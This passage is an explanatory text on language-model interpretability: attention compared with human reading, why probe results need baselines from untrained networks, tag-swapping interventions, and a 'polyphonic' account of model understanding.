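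Training on the questions made the networks' attention more like people's for local questions but not for global ones. After training, the deeper layers gave more weight to relevant words. Those words can be anywhere in the passage for a local question, but for a global question they tend to be near the beginning, where people spent more time. With global questions, the networks may have had less to learn about where the relevant words were, or they may have answered differently from people. The data don't settle which explanation is right. Even two readers who look at the same words can draw different conclusions from them.

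### Information that is present and information that is used

A hidden state can easily contain information that the network doesn't use. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a probe correctly described 64.9% of the beakers from the hidden states of an untrained network. The network's random vectors still differ from word to word, and the probe can learn which difference goes with which fact. A probe's score is therefore evidence about a trained language model only to the extent that it exceeds such a baseline. Even then, the model may not use the information when it answers.

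Changing the hidden states is a stronger test. Feng and Steinhardt swapped two tags and the model's answers swapped too, which showed that the model was using the tags to answer those questions. This may not hold for other texts, because they also found a task in which the models used another method.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's answer typically comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some reliable and some crude, which can support, replace or override one another. They therefore propose that a model understands something if it has sound circuitry for it, and if that circuitry is reliably active in the right cases and controls the output.

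On this account, a model that has a sound method may still use a shortcut, even when it answers correctly, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it lacks the method. For example, a model could store the bakery's owner in its hidden states and still answer with whichever name comes last in the passage. Researchers could test this by changing the stored owner and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Feng and Steinhardt did this with two-sentence texts. For a question about a whole novel, researchers would first have to find where the model stores a fact that the book never states in one place.
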